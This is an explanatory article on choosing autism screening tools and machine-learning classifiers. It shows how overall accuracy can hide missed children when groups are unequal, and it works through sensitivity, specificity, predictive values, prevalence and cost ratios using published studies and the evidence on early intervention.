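# Sensitivity or Overall Accuracy: Choosing Classifiers for Autism Screening

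## What autism screening does and how its errors are counted

Autism, or autism spectrum disorder (ASD), is a lifelong developmental condition that involves differences in social communication together with restricted or repetitive behavior and interests. Specialists diagnose it from a child's history and behavior, which takes hours of trained work, far more than health services can give every child. Autism screening is a short, standardized test given first to children in general to identify those who should have the full assessment. Any such test misses some autistic children and flags some children who are not autistic. Choosing between screening tools means deciding how to count these two kinds of mistake and how much each matters.

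### From surveillance to diagnosis

Pediatric guidance separates surveillance, screening and evaluation. *Promoting Optimal Development* (Lipkin and Macias, 2020), a clinical report of the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), describes surveillance as the ongoing effort to identify children who may be at risk of developmental delay. At each routine visit, the doctor asks about the parents' concerns, updates the child's developmental history, observes the child and notes risk factors. Screening adds a standardized test, given at set ages, because physicians who rely on judgment alone detect developmental disorders at low rates. Evaluation is the longer process of finding out which disorder, if any, a child has.

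A positive screen leads to an evaluation because the questionnaire cannot distinguish autism from other conditions that produce similar answers. A toddler who does not respond to his name may be autistic or hard of hearing, which is one reason Lipkin and Macias want a hearing test for any child whose development causes concern. In *Failure points in the early autism identification pathway for children*, Kurmashev and Karaieva (2026) describe a diagnostic assessment as covering developmental history, direct assessment of social communication and behavior, other possible explanations, and the support the child needs. They also cite the British guideline body NICE, which advises against using screening tools either to confirm autism or to rule it out.

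A negative screen means that a child seems to be at low risk for now. Surveillance continues, and if a parent or doctor is still worried, the guidance is to bring the child back early or, if the concern is serious, to refer the child anyway. In the United States, a child can enter an early intervention program without a diagnosis.

Clinics often fail to refer children after a positive autism screen. Kurmashev and Karaieva cite one study in which doctors referred only 31% of children who screened positive for specialist evaluation, and a larger one in which 40.2% of such children received at least one of the recommended referrals and 3.7% received all of them. Low referral rates limit what any screening tool can achieve. Suppose a test flags eight in ten autistic children and clinics refer four in ten of the children it flags, autistic or not. Then only about three in ten autistic children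 get a referral by this route. A test that flagged every autistic child would raise that to four in ten, while referring every flagged child would raise it to eight in ten.

### Who recommends screening every child

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) recommends screening all children for autism at 18 and 24 months, in addition to general developmental screening at 9, 18 and 30 months. *Identification, Evaluation, and Management of Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder*, a 2020 clinical report by Hyman, Levy and Myers, is the fullest statement of the policy. The recommendation also appears on the AAP's web page *Autism spectrum disorder resources for pediatricians*, last updated in January 2026. The AAP lists several tools there but does not endorse any of them.

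The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that weighs the evidence for preventive care, has not gone so far. Its statement, *Autism Spectrum Disorder in Young Children* (2016), gave screening an "I" grade, for insufficient evidence. The grade is neither for nor against screening, and it applies only to children aged 18 to 30 months about whom nobody has raised a concern. The panel accepted that the available tests can detect autism at that age and judged the harms to be small at most, but it could not find evidence of benefit. No trial had compared screened with unscreened children, and the treatment trials had mostly enrolled older children who came to clinics because someone had already noticed a problem. Children found by screening are likely to be younger and to have milder symptoms, so they may respond differently to treatment.

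Ten years later, the USPSTF has not replaced that statement, and in August 2026 its page was still marked "Update in Progress". The AAP knows the objection and recommends screening while the research continues. The two bodies disagree about what to do when a test works but nobody has measured its effect on children's lives.

### The M-CHAT-R/F

The standard example of a screening tool is the M-CHAT-R/F, short for Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers, Revised, with Follow-Up. The psychologists Diana Robins, Deborah Fein and Marianne Barton developed it for children aged 16 to 30 months. A parent or guardian answers 20 yes-or-no questions in about five minutes, according to the entry of the same name in CEBC's directory of child-welfare tools. The follow-up is an interview. The questions cover communication, pretend play, repetitive movement and joint attention, which means sharing interest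 in an object with another person, for instance by pointing.

Each answer that is not typical for the age scores one point. For 17 of the items the typical answer is yes. Items 2, 5 and 12 run the other way: they ask about possible signs of autism, such as unusual finger movements near the eyes, so there a yes scores the point. The official scoring sheet, M-CHAT (2015), then sorts the totals into bands:

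| Total score | Band | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Low | No further action; screen again later if the child is under 24 months |
| 3–7 | Medium | Hold the Follow-Up interview and rescore; refer if the new score is 2 or more |
| 8–20 | High | Refer at once |

The Follow-Up interview takes another five to ten minutes. A staff member reviews each answer that scored a point, to check that the parent understood the question and that the child really shows the behavior. A child who scored 5 on the written questionnaire may score 1 after the interview, and then needs no referral.

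According to the current instructions, M-CHAT (2025), the checklist's primary goal is to "maximize sensitivity", that is, to detect as many cases of autism as possible, which results in a high rate of false positives. The designers added the interview to reduce that rate. Many children who still screen positive after the interview are not autistic, but they are more likely than other children to have another developmental disorder or delay, so the instructions call for an evaluation after any positive screen. The March 2025 revision changed the word "risk" to "likelihood" throughout and did not change the scoring, according to BastionGPT's *M-CHAT-R/F Documentation*, a software vendor's guide. The checklist may not reach its sensitivity goal. In two large studies of routine care that Kurmashev and Karaieva describe, earlier versions flagged fewer than four in ten of the children who later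 received a diagnosis.

### What a machine-learning classifier adds

The M-CHAT-R is already a simple classifier, because it turns answers into a score and compares the score with a cut-off. Its developers made each item count for one point, whereas the developers of a machine-learning classifier derive the weights from records of children whose diagnosis they know. A training procedure adjusts a formula until it tends to give high scores to the autistic children in those records and low scores to the others.

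For a new child, the trained model returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. The score looks like a probability, but a score of 0.4 doesn't necessarily mean that four in ten children with that score are autistic. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the tool flags children who score at or above it. A child who scores 0.4 is referred if the threshold is 0.3 but not if it is 0.5. Sensitivity therefore depends on the threshold as well as the model, so a reported sensitivity is incomplete without the threshold.

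Learned weights also let screening tools use information that nobody could add up by hand. Arslan and Gül (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence–based developmental screening for pre-school children (ages 3–6)*, found 16 validation studies of such tools, which together used eight kinds of input. Some tools stay close to the checklist. One Chinese study of 6,049 toddlers, for example, applied machine learning to a shortened M-CHAT-R. EarliPoint tracks a toddler's eyes during videos of social scenes, and Canvas Dx combines a caregiver's questionnaire with home video and a clinician's answers. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorized both devices. Other tools use recordings of a child's voice, play on a tablet or wearable movement sensors. The largest study, from Israel, used the routine health records of 780,610 children and needed no new test.

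Models can also work from few inputs. *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that predicts a later diagnosis from a handful of early-life facts, including developmental milestones and eating behavior. Arslan and Gül conclude that no such tool can yet replace the M-CHAT-R/F at the 18- and 24-month visits, and see AI tools being used in the near term as a second step after it.

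### Four outcomes and five measures

Evaluators count errors the same way whether the screening tool is a checklist or a neural network. They compare the tool's answer for each child with a reference standard, ideally a specialist's diagnosis, and each comparison has four possible outcomes. The numbers in the table below are for an invented group of 100 children, 10 of whom are autistic.

| | Autistic | Not autistic | Total |
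|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True positive (TP): 8 | False alarm, or false positive (FP): 9 | 17 |
| **Not flagged** | Missed child, or false negative (FN): 2 | True negative (TN): 81 | 83 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Five measures come out of these four counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of autistic children whom the tool flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 8/10 = 80% |
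| Specificity | Share of non-autistic children whom the tool does not flag | TN / (TN + FP) | 81/90 = 90% |
| Accuracy | Share of all children whom the tool classifies correctly | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 89/100 = 89% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged children who are autistic | TP / (TP + FP) | 8/17 = 47% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of unflagged children who are not autistic | TN / (TN + FN) | 81/83 = 98% |

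People often confuse sensitivity with PPV. Both have the 8 correctly flagged children as the numerator. Sensitivity divides by the number of autistic children, which gives the share of them the tool caught, here 80%. A health service needs to know this if it wants to find autistic children. A parent who has just heard that a toddler screened positive wants to know the PPV, which divides by the number of flagged children and is 47% here.

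The NPV of 98% is also less reassuring than it sounds. Because 90% of these children were not autistic, a tool that flagged nobody would have an NPV of 90%.

Sensitivity and specificity each describe one group of children, so neither depends directly on how large the groups are. The other three measures do. Write π for the prevalence, the share of the tested group who are autistic. Autistic children whom the tool flags then make up π × sensitivity of the whole group, and false alarms make up (1 − π) × (1 − specificity). It follows that:

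- accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity
- PPV = π × sensitivity / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity))
- NPV = (1 − π) × specificity / ((1 − π) × specificity + π × (1 − sensitivity))

With π = 0.1, the first formula gives 0.08 + 0.81 = 0.89, as in the table. Nearly all of that comes from the specificity term, so accuracy can stay high even when a tool misses autistic children.

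### How common autism is

The invented group had one autistic child in ten to keep the numbers round. The current US figure is lower, at 1 in 31 children aged 8 (32.2 per 1,000), based on 2022 data from 16 sites. The figure for 2020 was 1 in 36. The 2022 figure comes from *Prevalence and Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children*, by Shaw, Williams and colleagues, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published in April 2025. The CDC web page *Autism Prevalence Varies Across US Communities* still gave 1 in 31 in June 2026, and *Rising Prevalence of Autism Linked to Detection, Not True Epidemic*, in Psychiatric News, still relied on the 2025 report that September. The Psychiatric News article describes a *JAMA Pediatrics* study that found a stable cumulative incidence across 12 successive birth cohorts, which suggests that better detection explains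 the long rise in reported prevalence.

The CDC figure describes 8-year-olds, while screening takes place at 18 and 24 months. The youngest group in the report, children aged 4, had a prevalence of 29.3 per 1,000, or about 1 in 34. The researchers counted children whose health or school records contained an autism diagnosis, a diagnostic code or eligibility for special education on grounds of autism. They did not examine any children, so the figure omits autistic children whom nobody had identified. The 16 sites are also not a representative sample of the country.

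At a prevalence of 1 in 31, a group of 3,100 children includes 100 who are autistic. The example tool, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, flags 80 of them and misses 20. It also flags 300 of the 3,000 children who are not autistic. The PPV is therefore 80/380, or 21%, less than half its value in the invented group, even though the tool's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

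Prevalence also varies by site, from 1 in 103 in Laredo, Texas, to 1 in 19 at the California site. At those rates, the formula gives the same tool a PPV of about 7% in Laredo and 31% in California. Shaw and colleagues suspect that much of the variation reflects local differences in services and diagnostic practice. If they are right, some of the children counted as false alarms in Laredo would be autistic but not yet diagnosed.

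## How accuracy hides missed children when the groups are unequal

Accuracy combines two results, one for the autistic children and one for everybody else. The formula from the previous section, with π for the prevalence, multiplies each result by the share of children it describes:

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

The multipliers π and 1 − π add up to 1, so accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity. It always lies between the two, closer to the one that describes the larger group. The weights depend only on the proportions of tested children with and without autism, not on how serious people consider a missed child or a false alarm to be.

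### What the weights do to a comparison

At a prevalence of 1 in 31, overall accuracy equals 1/31 of the sensitivity plus 30/31 of the specificity. A change of one percentage point in specificity therefore affects accuracy as much as a change of 30 points in sensitivity.

The example tool from the previous section has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Among 3,100 children, it misses 20 and wrongly flags 300, which makes 320 mistakes and an accuracy of 89.7%. A second tool with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 92% misses 50 children and wrongly flags 240, which makes 290 mistakes and an accuracy of 90.6%. Anyone choosing by accuracy would pick the second tool, which misses 30 more autistic children and wrongly flags 60 fewer children who aren't autistic. That trade might be defensible, but a buyer who looks only at accuracy won't see it.

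The weights that accuracy gives to sensitivity and specificity also differ between groups of children. Shaw and colleagues counted 49.2 autistic children per 1,000 boys and 14.3 per 1,000 girls, so specificity outweighs sensitivity by about 19 to 1 for boys and 69 to 1 for girls. This can make a tool look better in the group where it finds a smaller share of the autistic children. *Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers in a Neonatal High-Risk Population*, published in March 2026, gives results for children who had serious risk factors at birth, such as extreme prematurity. The M-CHAT caught 64.0% of the autistic boys and 55.6% of the autistic girls, with specificities of 89.0% and 93.8%. The published predictive values imply that about 9% of the boys and 3% of the girls were autistic, which puts accuracy at about 87% for boys and 93% for girls. The study had few autistic girls, and the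 confidence interval for their sensitivity runs from 35% to 74%, so the checklist may catch girls and boys equally well. Even so, the six-point difference in accuracy is not evidence that it catches girls better.

### When flagging nobody scores higher

A screening rule that flags nobody has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%. Its accuracy is therefore 1 − π, the share of children who are not autistic. At a prevalence of 1 in 31, that is 96.8%.

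A widely used checklist scored worse than this rule in routine care. *Accuracy of Autism Screening in a Large Pediatric Network* (Guthrie, Wallis and colleagues, 2019) followed 25,999 toddlers in Philadelphia whose clinics used the M-CHAT/F, the forerunner of the M-CHAT-R/F. Autism prevalence was 2.2%, and the checklist's sensitivity was 38.8%. *Autism Screening with Follow-Up Overidentifies Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Shaughnessy, 2020), a short digest of the study for family doctors, gives the specificity as 94.9%. The table applies these figures to 10,000 children. Its last column shows a hypothetical checklist with twice the sensitivity and the same specificity.

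| Per 10,000 children | M-CHAT/F | Flag nobody | Twice the sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic children caught | 85 | 0 | 171 |
| Autistic children missed | 135 | 220 | 49 |
| False alarms | 499 | 0 | 499 |
| Others correctly unflagged | 9,281 | 9,780 | 9,281 |
| All mistakes | 634 | 220 | 548 |
| **Accuracy** | **93.7%** | **97.8%** | **94.5%** |

The checklist was 93.7% accurate but missed 135 of the 220 autistic children in every 10,000 screened. Labeling every child non-autistic would have missed all 220 and scored four points higher on accuracy. Doubling the checklist's sensitivity would find about 85 more autistic children per 10,000 but add less than one point of accuracy, the same gain as removing 85 of the 499 false alarms.

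In the announcement by Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, Guthrie asked pediatricians to continue screening with the M-CHAT/F despite the result, while bearing in mind that the tool misses some autistic children.

Shaughnessy describes the checklist as effective in ruling out autism and cites its NPV of 98.6%, but 97.8% of these toddlers were not autistic in the first place. A negative screen lowered a child's chance of being autistic from 2.2% to 1.4%, which is modest reassurance for a parent who was already concerned.

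A tool beats the flag-nobody rule on accuracy only if its PPV exceeds 50%. The rule misclassifies every autistic child, both those the tool would catch (TP) and those it would miss (FN). The tool misclassifies the children it misses (FN) and those it flags wrongly (FP). Both totals include FN, so the tool makes fewer mistakes only if TP is greater than FP, which means that more than half of the children it flags are autistic.

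A screening tool is more accurate than flagging nobody only if its PPV is above 50%, and few tools for the general population come near that. The M-CHAT/F had a PPV of 14.6% in Philadelphia. Among the high-risk newborns of the 2026 study, where autism was more common, the M-CHAT's PPV was 31.4%. Its accuracy there works out to about 89%, compared with 94% for flagging nobody. At a prevalence of 1 in 31, a tool that catches 80% of autistic children needs a specificity above 97.3% to be more accurate than flagging nobody. A tool designed to miss few children even if it raises many false alarms, such as the M-CHAT-R/F, will usually fall short of this.

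The same arithmetic applies to prediction models. *Early Prediction of Autistic Spectrum Disorder Using Developmental Surveillance Data* (Amit, Bilu and colleagues, 2024) describes models built from the routine checkup records of 1.2 million Israeli children, 1.55% of whom were autistic. The researchers set each model's threshold to give 95% specificity, then compared the models by sensitivity rather than accuracy. At 24 months, the fullest model caught 48.1% of autistic children, while a model using only demographic and birth information caught 11.8%. The fullest model found four times as many autistic children, but at the cohort's prevalence the two models' accuracies would have been 94.3% and 93.7%.

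Both figures are below the 98.45% accuracy of flagging nobody in this cohort. The fullest model could beat that figure if it flagged far fewer children. Amit and colleagues report that 78.3% of the children in the top 0.1% of its scores were autistic. If a health service screened 100,000 children and flagged only the top 100, it would find 78 of the 1,550 autistic children, miss about 1,470 and raise 22 false alarms, with an accuracy of 98.51%. At the threshold that Amit and colleagues used, the model would find about 750 autistic children and raise about 4,900 false alarms, and its accuracy would be four percentage points lower. Tuning this model for accuracy would therefore make it almost useless for screening.

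### Archives in which almost everyone was autistic

Many early machine-learning studies of autism had the opposite imbalance, with few non-autistic people in their data. The developers needed detailed records with a known diagnosis, and the largest collections of these came from research on autistic people.

*Use of Artificial Intelligence to Shorten the Behavioral Diagnosis of Autism* (Wall, Dally and colleagues, 2012) examines whether fewer questions from the Autism Diagnostic Interview-Revised (ADI-R) would lead to the same classification. In the full interview, a professional asks a child's caregiver 93 questions, which can take up to two and a half hours. The training data came from 891 people with an autism diagnosis and 75 who did not meet the criteria. A rule that flags everyone in this data has an accuracy of 92.2% and a sensitivity of 100%.

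Other archives were just as lopsided. *Mobile detection of autism through machine learning on home video* (Tariq, Daniels and colleagues, 2018) lists the data behind eight classifiers from the same research group. One used data from 612 autistic people and 15 others, so flagging everyone would be 97.6% accurate. The two archives in *Sparsifying machine learning models identify stable subsets of predictive features* were much larger, but autistic people outnumbered the rest by 1,319 to 70 and by 2,870 to 273.

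When the groups are this unequal, neither high accuracy nor high sensitivity alone shows that a classifier is useful. A rule that flags every child misses no autistic children, but a clinic using it would refer every child for a full assessment. Sensitivity therefore needs to be interpreted together with specificity.

The archive holds 891 autistic people and 75 others, so one point of sensitivity moves accuracy as much as 12 points of specificity. The effect is visible in Wall and colleagues' comparison of 15 algorithms. One of them, J48graft, classified all the autistic people correctly but wrongly flagged 15 of the 75 others, a fifth of them, and its accuracy was still 98.4%. The winner, a decision tree that needed only seven of the 93 questions, made one mistake, wrongly flagging one of the 75, for an accuracy of 99.9%.

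Wall and colleagues then tried the seven questions on two more collections, which together included 1,976 autistic people and 17 others. The classifier missed one autistic person and wrongly flagged 8 of the 17 others, so its specificity was 53%, about what a coin toss would achieve. Its accuracy was 99.5%, compared with 99.1% for flagging everybody.

This may understate the classifier's performance. Seventeen people are too few to establish its specificity, and all eight people it wrongly flagged had scored on the autism spectrum on a different diagnostic instrument. Wall and colleagues acknowledged the shortage and tried to make up for it with simulated people. The classifier's specificity was 99.9% on a first set of 1,000 and 93.8% on a second set, which they built to fall just short of the criteria for autism. But they drew the first set from the answers of the 92 non-autistic people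 in their data, so it could not test how the classifier would perform on people unlike those 92. They wrote that a new study should aim for equal numbers of autistic and non-autistic people.

Accuracy measured on such an archive is a poor guide to accuracy in a general clinic. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, propose recalculating accuracy for the prevalence that doctors will meet in practice. Their example is a test for coronary disease that was 71% accurate in a study of 350 patients, 65% of whom had the disease. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the test's accuracy would be 89% at a prevalence of 5% and 63% at a prevalence of 90%.

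The same recalculation would lower the seven-question classifier's accuracy from 99.5% to 54% at a prevalence of 1 in 31, using the specificity of 53% from the 17 real people. With the 93.8% specificity from the second simulated set, accuracy would be 94.0%, still below the 96.8% for flagging nobody. Both figures are only illustrations, because the ADI-R is a diagnostic interview and the non-autistic people in a research archive may not resemble ordinary toddlers.

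### Why some researchers average the two recalls

By 2018 Wall's group was summarizing its classifiers with a different number. Tariq and colleagues report the unweighted average recall, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Recall here means the share of a group that the classifier gets right, so specificity is the recall of the non-autistic group. Each group counts for half the score, however many people are in it. Flagging everybody therefore scores (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, and so does flagging nobody, whichever group is larger.

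On the 1,976 autistic people and 17 others, the seven-question classifier has an accuracy of 99.5%, but the unweighted average of its sensitivity and specificity is 76%. Tariq and colleagues also describe a later trial of this classifier on 222 children, 69 of them autistic. Its sensitivity was 89.9% and its specificity 79.7%, for an average of 84.8%. That is much lower than the 99.9% accuracy from 2012, and the change of measure does not explain the gap, since the average on the original archive would have been over 99%. The classifier did worse on new children, mostly in specificity, which could barely be measured with the old archives.

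The choice of measure can also change which model ranks first. Tariq and colleagues report test results for two classifiers from the archive of 1,319 autistic people and 70 others. The first had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 58%, and the second had 93% and 67%. With the archive's mix of people, their accuracies would be 96.0% and 91.7%, so the second would be less accurate than flagging everybody (95.0%). The second classifier's unweighted average of sensitivity and specificity is slightly higher, at 80% against 78%. At a prevalence of 1 in 31, its accuracy would also be higher, at 68% against 59%. The test set held only a fifth of the archive, so the specificities were measured on about 14 people, and the two-point difference in the averages could easily be chance. But any two tools with these sensitivities and specificities would show the same reversal in accuracy.

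Another solution is to test on equal groups. Kassraian-Fard, Matthis and colleagues (2016), in *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, warn that when one group is nine times as large as the other, performance on it counts nine times as much toward overall accuracy. For their own brain-scan study, they selected 77 autistic and 77 non-autistic people. With equal groups, accuracy equals the unweighted average, and a rule that gives everyone the same answer scores 50%. Their classifiers reached about 60% to 70%. These results are weak, but they are better than no test, whereas the Philadelphia checklist's 93.7% was not.

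Giving the two groups equal weight is also a convention. It prevents a rule that gives every child the same label from scoring well, but a health service may have good reasons to care more about one kind of mistake than the other.

### Checking a reported accuracy

The most useful check takes a few seconds and consists of comparing the reported accuracy with the larger group's share of the sample. Classifying everyone as part of the larger group would give an accuracy equal to that share.

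A comparison of eye-tracking methods from 2021 shows how much this can reveal. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Dictionary Learning for Autism Spectrum Disorder Identification*, took existing recordings of where people looked when they saw pictures of faces, and tested six ways of turning the recordings into a classification. One dataset consisted of 19 autistic and 46 non-autistic young adults. The six accuracies ran from 72% to 75%, which might pass for a fair start on a hard problem. The larger group, however, made up 70.8% of the sample. The sensitivities and specificities that Liu and colleagues report correspond to these counts:

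| Method | Autistic adults found (of 19) | Others correctly unflagged (of 46) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 46 | 70.8% |
| K-means | 3 | 44 | 72.3% |
| Mean shift | 4 | 43 | 72.3% |
| Class k-means | 3 | 45 | 73.8% |
| Class mean shift | 5 | 43 | 73.8% |
| Discriminative mode seeking | 5 | 44 | 75.4% |
| Liu and colleagues' new method | 6 | 43 | 75.4% |

All the specificities are above 93%, while the sensitivities lie between 16% and 32%. The best method missed 13 of the 19 autistic adults and classified only three more people correctly than a rule that flags nobody. The threshold may partly explain this. The new method had an AUC of 75%, so it ranked autistic above non-autistic adults more often than chance would. With a lower threshold, it would probably have identified more of the autistic adults but also produced more false alarms.

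The same method did far better on children. That dataset had 29 autistic and 58 non-autistic children, so flagging nobody would have been 66.7% accurate, with 29 mistakes. The method made 7 mistakes, for an accuracy of 92.0%, a sensitivity of 96.6% and a specificity of 89.7%. Liu and colleagues suspect that it did worse on adults because years of therapy and social training had made the autistic adults' gaze more typical.

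The check tests only the accuracy figure, so it can't show whether the tool is worth using. The M-CHAT/F fails the check in Philadelphia but still found 85 autistic children in every 10,000. When the Israeli model flags only the top 0.1% of children, it passes the check but misses 95% of the autistic ones. To judge a tool, a reader also needs the sensitivity, the specificity and the number of people behind each. If a paper gives an accuracy without the sizes of the two groups, the reader can't do the check and should set the figure aside.

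## What a missed child and a false alarm each cost

Overall accuracy counts a missed child and a false alarm equally. The case for putting sensitivity first is that their consequences differ. When the tool wrongly flags a child, a follow-up interview or a specialist corrects the mistake, after some worry and a few hours of professional time. Nobody routinely rechecks negative results, so an autistic child whom the tool misses may go without help until a parent or doctor grows concerned for some other reason. On this view, a screening tool should miss as few autistic children as possible, and health services should accept the false alarms.

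How bad a miss is compared with a false alarm is largely a factual question. It depends on how long missed children wait, whether the wait harms them, and how easily the next stage clears up a false alarm. How bad a miss has to be to justify choosing the more sensitive of two tools depends on the tools being compared, and a short formula gives the threshold for any pair.

### The expected cost and the break-even rule

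Let C(miss) stand for the harm from one missed child and C(alarm) for the harm from one false alarm, both in the same unit, such as money or hours. Missed children make up π × (1 − sensitivity) of everyone screened, and false alarms make up (1 − π) × (1 − specificity). The expected cost per child screened is therefore:

expected cost = π × C(miss) × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − π) × C(alarm) × (1 − specificity)

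If both costs equal C, the right-hand side simplifies to C × (1 − accuracy), so the most accurate tool has the lowest cost. Anyone who ranks tools by accuracy is assuming, knowingly or not, that a missed child and a false alarm do equal harm.

When the costs differ, only their ratio matters for the choice. Suppose one tool is more sensitive and the other more specific. Moving to the more sensitive tool saves π × C(miss) × (sensitivity gained) per child screened and adds (1 − π) × C(alarm) × (specificity lost). The move pays if the saving is larger than the addition. Rearranging gives the break-even rule, under which the more sensitive tool is better only if:

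C(miss) / C(alarm) > [(1 − π) / π] × (specificity lost / sensitivity gained)

The left side is the cost ratio, which is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed child. The right side is the number of extra false alarms for each extra autistic child found.

The table applies the rule to four choices. The first compares the example tool from earlier sections with its less sensitive rival. The next two use the Philadelphia results for the M-CHAT/F. Amit and colleagues quote a sensitivity of 49.6% and a specificity of 93.7% for repeated screening there, against 38.8% and 94.9% without it. The last uses an invented tool that catches 90% of autistic children but wrongly flags 20% of the others.

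| More sensitive option | Alternative | Prevalence | Extra autistic children found per 10,000 | Extra false alarms per 10,000 | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 90% | Sensitivity 50%, specificity 92% | 1 in 31 | 97 | 194 | 2 |
| M-CHAT/F, repeated | M-CHAT/F, once | 2.2% | 24 | 117 | 5 |
| M-CHAT/F, once | No screening | 2.2% | 85 | 499 | 6 |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 80% | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 90% | 1 in 31 | 32 | 968 | 30 |

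Choosing by accuracy would rule out the more sensitive option in every row, because each break-even ratio is above 1. Someone who thinks a missed child is ten times as bad as a false alarm would choose that option in the first three rows but not in the last. The ratios also depend on prevalence, and the first row's ratio of 2 would be about 7 at the prevalence found in Laredo and about 1.2 at that of the California site.

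When the alternative is no screening, the break-even ratio equals (1 − PPV) / PPV. In 2016 the USPSTF relied on two large US trials in which the PPV of the M-CHAT/F and its successor was about 50%, so screening is worthwhile if a missed child is worse than a false alarm. In Philadelphia the PPV was 14.6%, so a missed child must be about 6 times as bad as a false alarm. For girls there, Shaughnessy gives a PPV of 7.7%, which raises the ratio to 12.

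The formula gives every missed child the same weight and leaves out the cost of running the screen. It also assumes that the thousandth false alarm does no more harm than the first, an assumption that fails when assessors are short of time.

### How long a missed child waits

For many missed children, the harm is a delayed diagnosis. *Primary Care Autism Screening and Later Autism Diagnosis* (2020) followed 36,233 toddlers at 20 clinics in Utah. Autistic children who had screened positive on the M-CHAT were diagnosed at 38.5 months on average, compared with 48.5 months for those who had not been screened. Shaughnessy reports that in a Philadelphia study led by Whitney Guthrie, autistic children who had screened positive were diagnosed 7.45 months earlier than those who had screened negative. Guthrie cites this earlier diagnosis as an important reason to keep universal screening, according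 to The Transmitter's *Standard screen misses majority of toddlers with autism*.

Both gaps probably reflect more than the effect of screening. A child with obvious signs is more likely to screen positive on the checklist and also more likely to be diagnosed early without it, so some of the seven to ten months would probably have existed without screening. In Utah, the unscreened children also differed from the rest in ways that could affect when they were diagnosed, such as being more likely to be Hispanic. But the Utah clinics routinely skipped the follow-up interview and referred children unevenly, so the same checklist with prompt follow-up might have led to even earlier diagnoses.

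A child missed by screening can still be diagnosed later if doctors keep watching. *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder in Toddlers* reports on 48 children who received an autism diagnosis, 12 of whom had screened negative at 18 months. Doctors at community health centers became concerned about these 12 at around 27 months and referred them. They were diagnosed at about 30 months, a year after the negative screen. In a larger Australian program described by Kurmashev and Karaieva, checks between 12 and 24 months caught 61.5% of autistic children, and a further check at 42 months raised the estimated figure to 96.1%.

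Both results make surveillance look somewhat better than it is, because a study can count only the missed children who were identified later. An autistic child who reaches adulthood without a diagnosis appears in the data as not autistic. A negative screen may also delay diagnosis by giving a doctor grounds to reassure a worried parent. Kurmashev and Karaieva cite US survey data on 1,420 autistic children in which passive or reassuring responses to parents' concerns were associated with longer delays than active ones. The survey had no question about whether a screening result had prompted the reassurance.

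### What the lost months are worth

A delay of seven to ten months does little harm if help works just as well afterward. The most direct evidence that earlier help works better comes from a randomized trial by Guthrie and other researchers, which The Transmitter's *Autism intervention before age 2 may aid social, language skills* describes along with outside criticism. The team trained the parents of 82 autistic toddlers to practice social communication with their children during everyday activities. Half the families began with individual coaching two or three times a week for nine months, while the others began with a weekly group class, and then they swapped. Every family received both forms of training, but one group of children started the individual coaching phase at about 18 months old and the other at about 27 months.

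The early starters gained more in language, social communication and daily living skills. The difference in starting age is close to the delays seen in Utah and Philadelphia, which makes the trial unusually relevant. But Micheal Sandbank, an autism researcher who was not involved, noted that the results were not all consistent. On one standard test, the children who began with individual coaching improved their expressive language no more in the first nine months than in the second. Some of the favorable results also came from ratings by parents, who knew which coaching they were receiving. Wendy Ungar, a health economist in Toronto, judged the trial well designed overall, but said that parents who had individual coaching first could still use what they had learned from it in the group phase.

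The ages of the children in the trial limit what it can show about screening. Its late starters were 27 months old, almost a year younger than the screen-positive children in Utah were at diagnosis (38.5 months). Autism-specific therapy often starts only after diagnosis, even where general early intervention can start sooner. The trial supports finding children in time to start therapy by 18 months, which neither of these screening programs typically achieved, but it does not directly show what a child gains from starting at 38 months instead of 48.

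Pooled results are less encouraging. In *Efficacy of very early interventions on neurodevelopmental outcomes for infants and toddlers*, McGlade, Whittingham and colleagues (2023) combined 12 randomized trials with 715 children under two. They found no significant effect on clinician-assessed autism symptoms, cognition or language. The estimate for cognition was 0.05 standard deviations, less than one point on an IQ-type scale, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.29. These trials compared treatment with usual care, whereas Guthrie's compared an earlier start with a later one. They also included infants with only a raised likelihood of autism, some of whom would never have been diagnosed, which may have diluted the effect.

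Results are better across a wider age range. In *The Efficacy of Early Interventions for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders*, Daniolou, Pandis and Znoj (2022) pooled 33 trials with 2,581 children aged 1 to 11. They found gains of about a third of a standard deviation in cognition and daily living skills, but none in language. It is unclear how much of such gains would remain under strict measurement. In *Advances in supporting development in autistic children and youth*, Penner, Zwaigenbaum and colleagues (2026) review a large meta-analysis by Sandbank's group that covers children under eight. Several kinds of therapy had significant effects across all the randomized trials, but fewer effects remained after the group removed outcomes reported by caregivers or teachers. After it also removed outcomes at high risk of detection bias, where the person scoring a child may know who received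 treatment, the only remaining effect was a reduction in measured autistic features from therapies that teach skills through play and daily routines.

A companion analysis of 144 studies found no link between the amount of therapy, including its overall duration, and the size of its effect. This weakens one common argument for starting early, that a child who starts later loses months of treatment. The same treatment might still work better in a younger child.

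Missing an autistic child therefore probably does some harm, but nobody knows how much. Test scores may not capture all of it. Penner and colleagues note that autistic people value acceptance and inclusion, which few trials measure, and an earlier diagnosis can bring support for parents even where therapy changes little.

### What a false alarm costs

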